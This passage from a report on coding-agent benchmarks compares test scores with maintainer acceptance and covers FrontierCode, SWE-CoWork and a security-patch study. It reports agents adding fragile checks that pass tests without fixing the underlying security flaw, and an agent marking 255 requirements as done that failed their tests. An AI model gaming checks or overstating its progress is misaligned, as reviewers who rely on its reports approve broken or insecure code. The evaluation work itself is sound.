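Even minimal feedback can help. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) tested ten agents on chains of 20 requests, in which each request built on the code from the previous one. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chained requests, compared with 95% when they received requests one at a time. Telling an agent once that its work was wrong and allowing one attempt at repair raised the 51% to 59%. Maintainers' comments contain much more information, so they might help more.

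### Whether acceptance improved over time

Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates across the five models METR studied. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR regards the trend as weak evidence.

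METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in a person's working time, at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

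The individual figures are rough because METR had to extrapolate from Verified tasks, most of which are similar in length. Still, every model has a much shorter horizon under the maintainers' standard.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further and argues that LLMs' programming ability had not improved for over a year. It fits several lines to the five acceptance rates, each time leaving out one model and predicting its rate from the others. A flat line had a lower mean squared error (0.0100) than a rising line (0.0129).

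Those errors mean that the flat line typically missed by 10 percentage points and the rising line by 11.4. With only five models, a difference this small is very weak evidence for either line. The choice of tasks alone also gives each acceptance rate a standard error of about four points, so the data could easily fail to reveal a real improvement. The post's narrower claim, that METR's data do not show that acceptance rose after early 2025, is sound.

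### FrontierCode: writing the review down in advance

The most recent model in METR's study dates from late 2025, and extending the study to newer ones would mean paying maintainers to read every new patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents Cognition's alternative, in which maintainers write down what they would require of a patch and a program applies those criteria to any number of attempts.

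More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The grader combines several kinds of check:

- Hidden tests check what the program does. For some tasks, a language model first adjusts them to fit the agent's function names or wording, so a patch like the invented `leap_year` fix could pass.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. A test that passes there does not detect the problem.
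- Limits on scope stop the agent from editing unrelated files or making needlessly large changes.
- The project's build and style tools must run without errors.
- A language model judges qualities such as readability against written instructions.

Some criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. If a benchmark score is 40%, at least 40% of attempts passed every blocker, and usually more did, because a patch that passes every blocker can still lose points for style.

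Each author tested the criteria by trying to pass them with a deliberately bad solution and by writing a valid solution unlike the original. SWE-bench had no comparable step. Writing a different valid solution addresses the problem of over-strict tests, which OpenAI found in its audits.

One task shows how demanding a blocker can be. The agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it wherever a C++ program prints a warning. In simplified form, these are the version the maintainer requires and the one Claude Opus 4.8 kept writing:

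```cpp
// Required
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n" << "Second line\n";

// Claude Opus 4.8
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both print the same text in the same place, so an ordinary test would accept either. But if the developers later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second line of Opus's warning would still go to the screen. The objection is reasonable, and the patch scores zero under FrontierCode's rules, though another maintainer might have merged it and tidied it up afterwards.

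Claude Opus 4.8 led the first results with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. The table compares it with version 1.1, an earlier revision:

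| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These scores don't estimate how often a real project would merge an agent's work. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because Cognition's checks had found subtle faults. Some merged human patches might therefore fail. METR could interpret its acceptance rates because it knew that human patches scored 68%, but Lu and colleagues give no such baseline.

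Cognition also has a commercial interest, because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and SWE-2 is its own model. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's score. On version 2.0, SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth of the eight models. Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition built SWE-2, lost about as many points, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks. Cognition published this result even though it made its own product look worse, which is some reason to trust the benchmark.

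Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot inspect the criteria, and its claim of better grading is hard to check. The June announcement describes an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro first as a lower rate of false accepts, then as fewer false accepts and false rejects combined. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* republishes the scores from Cognition's leaderboard, but Epoch AI did not run the models itself.

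### Security patches that leave the hole open

A superficial fix does more damage when the bug is a security hole, because an attacker will look for the route that the patch missed. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026), a study from the password-manager company 1Password, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recent vulnerabilities. These vulnerabilities were in Google Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, the messaging system Apache ActiveMQ, and two AI tools, Spring AI and Gemini CLI.

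The models sometimes had one attempt, sometimes could revise their patches using a validator, and sometimes could explore freely. The researchers also varied how complete and accurate the prompts were. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the vulnerability and had no unintended effects.

Both models had a low success rate. They often protected only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without fixing the root cause. Some patches fixed the vulnerability but subtly changed how the program behaved. An agent that revises its patch until an example attack stops working is especially likely to add a fragile check, because it can stop once that one attack is blocked.

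Six vulnerabilities are too few to estimate how often agents fail at security work in general. Mierczuk and colleagues chose severe ones whose official fixes were complicated and touched several parts of the code, so simpler vulnerabilities may be easier to repair. The two models that wrote the patches also graded them, each assessing its own and the other's, and people examined the disagreements. The study would therefore have missed any flaw that both models overlooked, and it would have counted a good patch as a failure if both rejected it for a harmless difference from the official fix.

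### SWE-CoWork: many tests passed, few assignments finished

FrontierCode and the 1Password study apply stricter standards to a patch. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) keeps tests as the standard but makes the assignment more like a job. An agent receives a short briefing and joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what is needed. It has to ask them questions, resolve contradictions, write the code and report what it has done. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real repository.

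The assignments are far larger than SWE-bench tasks. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files on average, and the agent has eight hours. The two best models passed most of the fail-to-pass tests but finished very few assignments:

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
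|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

Much of the difference between the columns comes from the scoring rule, which counts an assignment as unfinished if it fails a single test. If an assignment had six independent requirements and an agent had a 63% chance of meeting each, it would meet all six only 6% of the time. One over-strict test would also fail an otherwise complete assignment. The 8% fairly measures how often the work could be used without further changes, but it greatly understates how much of the work the agent did.

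Missing information was only part of the problem. When GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start, it passed about 79% of the tests but still completed only eight assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 usually put its first question to the right colleague, yet it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues, and real ones might have come back with the answer unprompted.

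Opus 5.5 listed 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. This is the most worrying result for a reviewer, because a maintainer who relied on the agent's reports would approve a lot of unfinished work.

### The price of a better grade

Human review can catch faults that tests miss, but a single reviewer's verdict is not very reliable. Suppose maintainers accept 68% of good patches, as METR's baseline suggests, and never accept a bad one. A true gap of 20 points between two agents would then appear as 13.6 points, about the same as on SWE-bench Pro with Datacurve's error rates. Dividing the observed gap by 0.68 corrects it on average but also magnifies the random error, so a study would need roughly twice as many tasks as it would with error-free review. If some of the reference patches deserved rejection by today's standards, reviewers are more reliable than the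 68% figure implies.

Having several reviewers for each patch would reduce the noise but cost much more. METR assigned each patch to one maintainer, even at scikit-learn, where it had two maintainers, so its results do not directly show how often two people would disagree. Many cases are probably hard to settle, since Wang and colleagues could not reach a verdict on about two-thirds of the patches they read closely.

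A rubric such as FrontierCode's applies the same criteria to every agent, so it is better than individual reviews for ranking models. But it still reflects its original author's preferences, and an unreasonable blocker will reject good patches every time. Preparing the 150 tasks, at 40 hours each, also took maintainers at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Grading another model then takes little extra work, whereas METR's method needs new reviews for every patch.

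Language models could reduce the work of reviewing patches if their judgements were good enough, but the evidence is conflicting. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark that covers the whole process of resolving an issue, a model judge agreed with human annotators in over 95% of cases. But no agent fully solved more than 14% of the complete tasks, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with people on most of those tasks. Gupta found that agents asked whether a piece of code was correct were right only 53% of the time, little better than guessing.

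The model in Ugare and Chandra's experiment did much better than the judge in Gupta's. This may be because it had the reference patch and the hidden tests, or because the mistakes in Gupta's experiment were ones that agents had already missed. A maintainer with a new bug has no reference patch or hidden tests, so a model's approval is a poor substitute for a person's review in that case.
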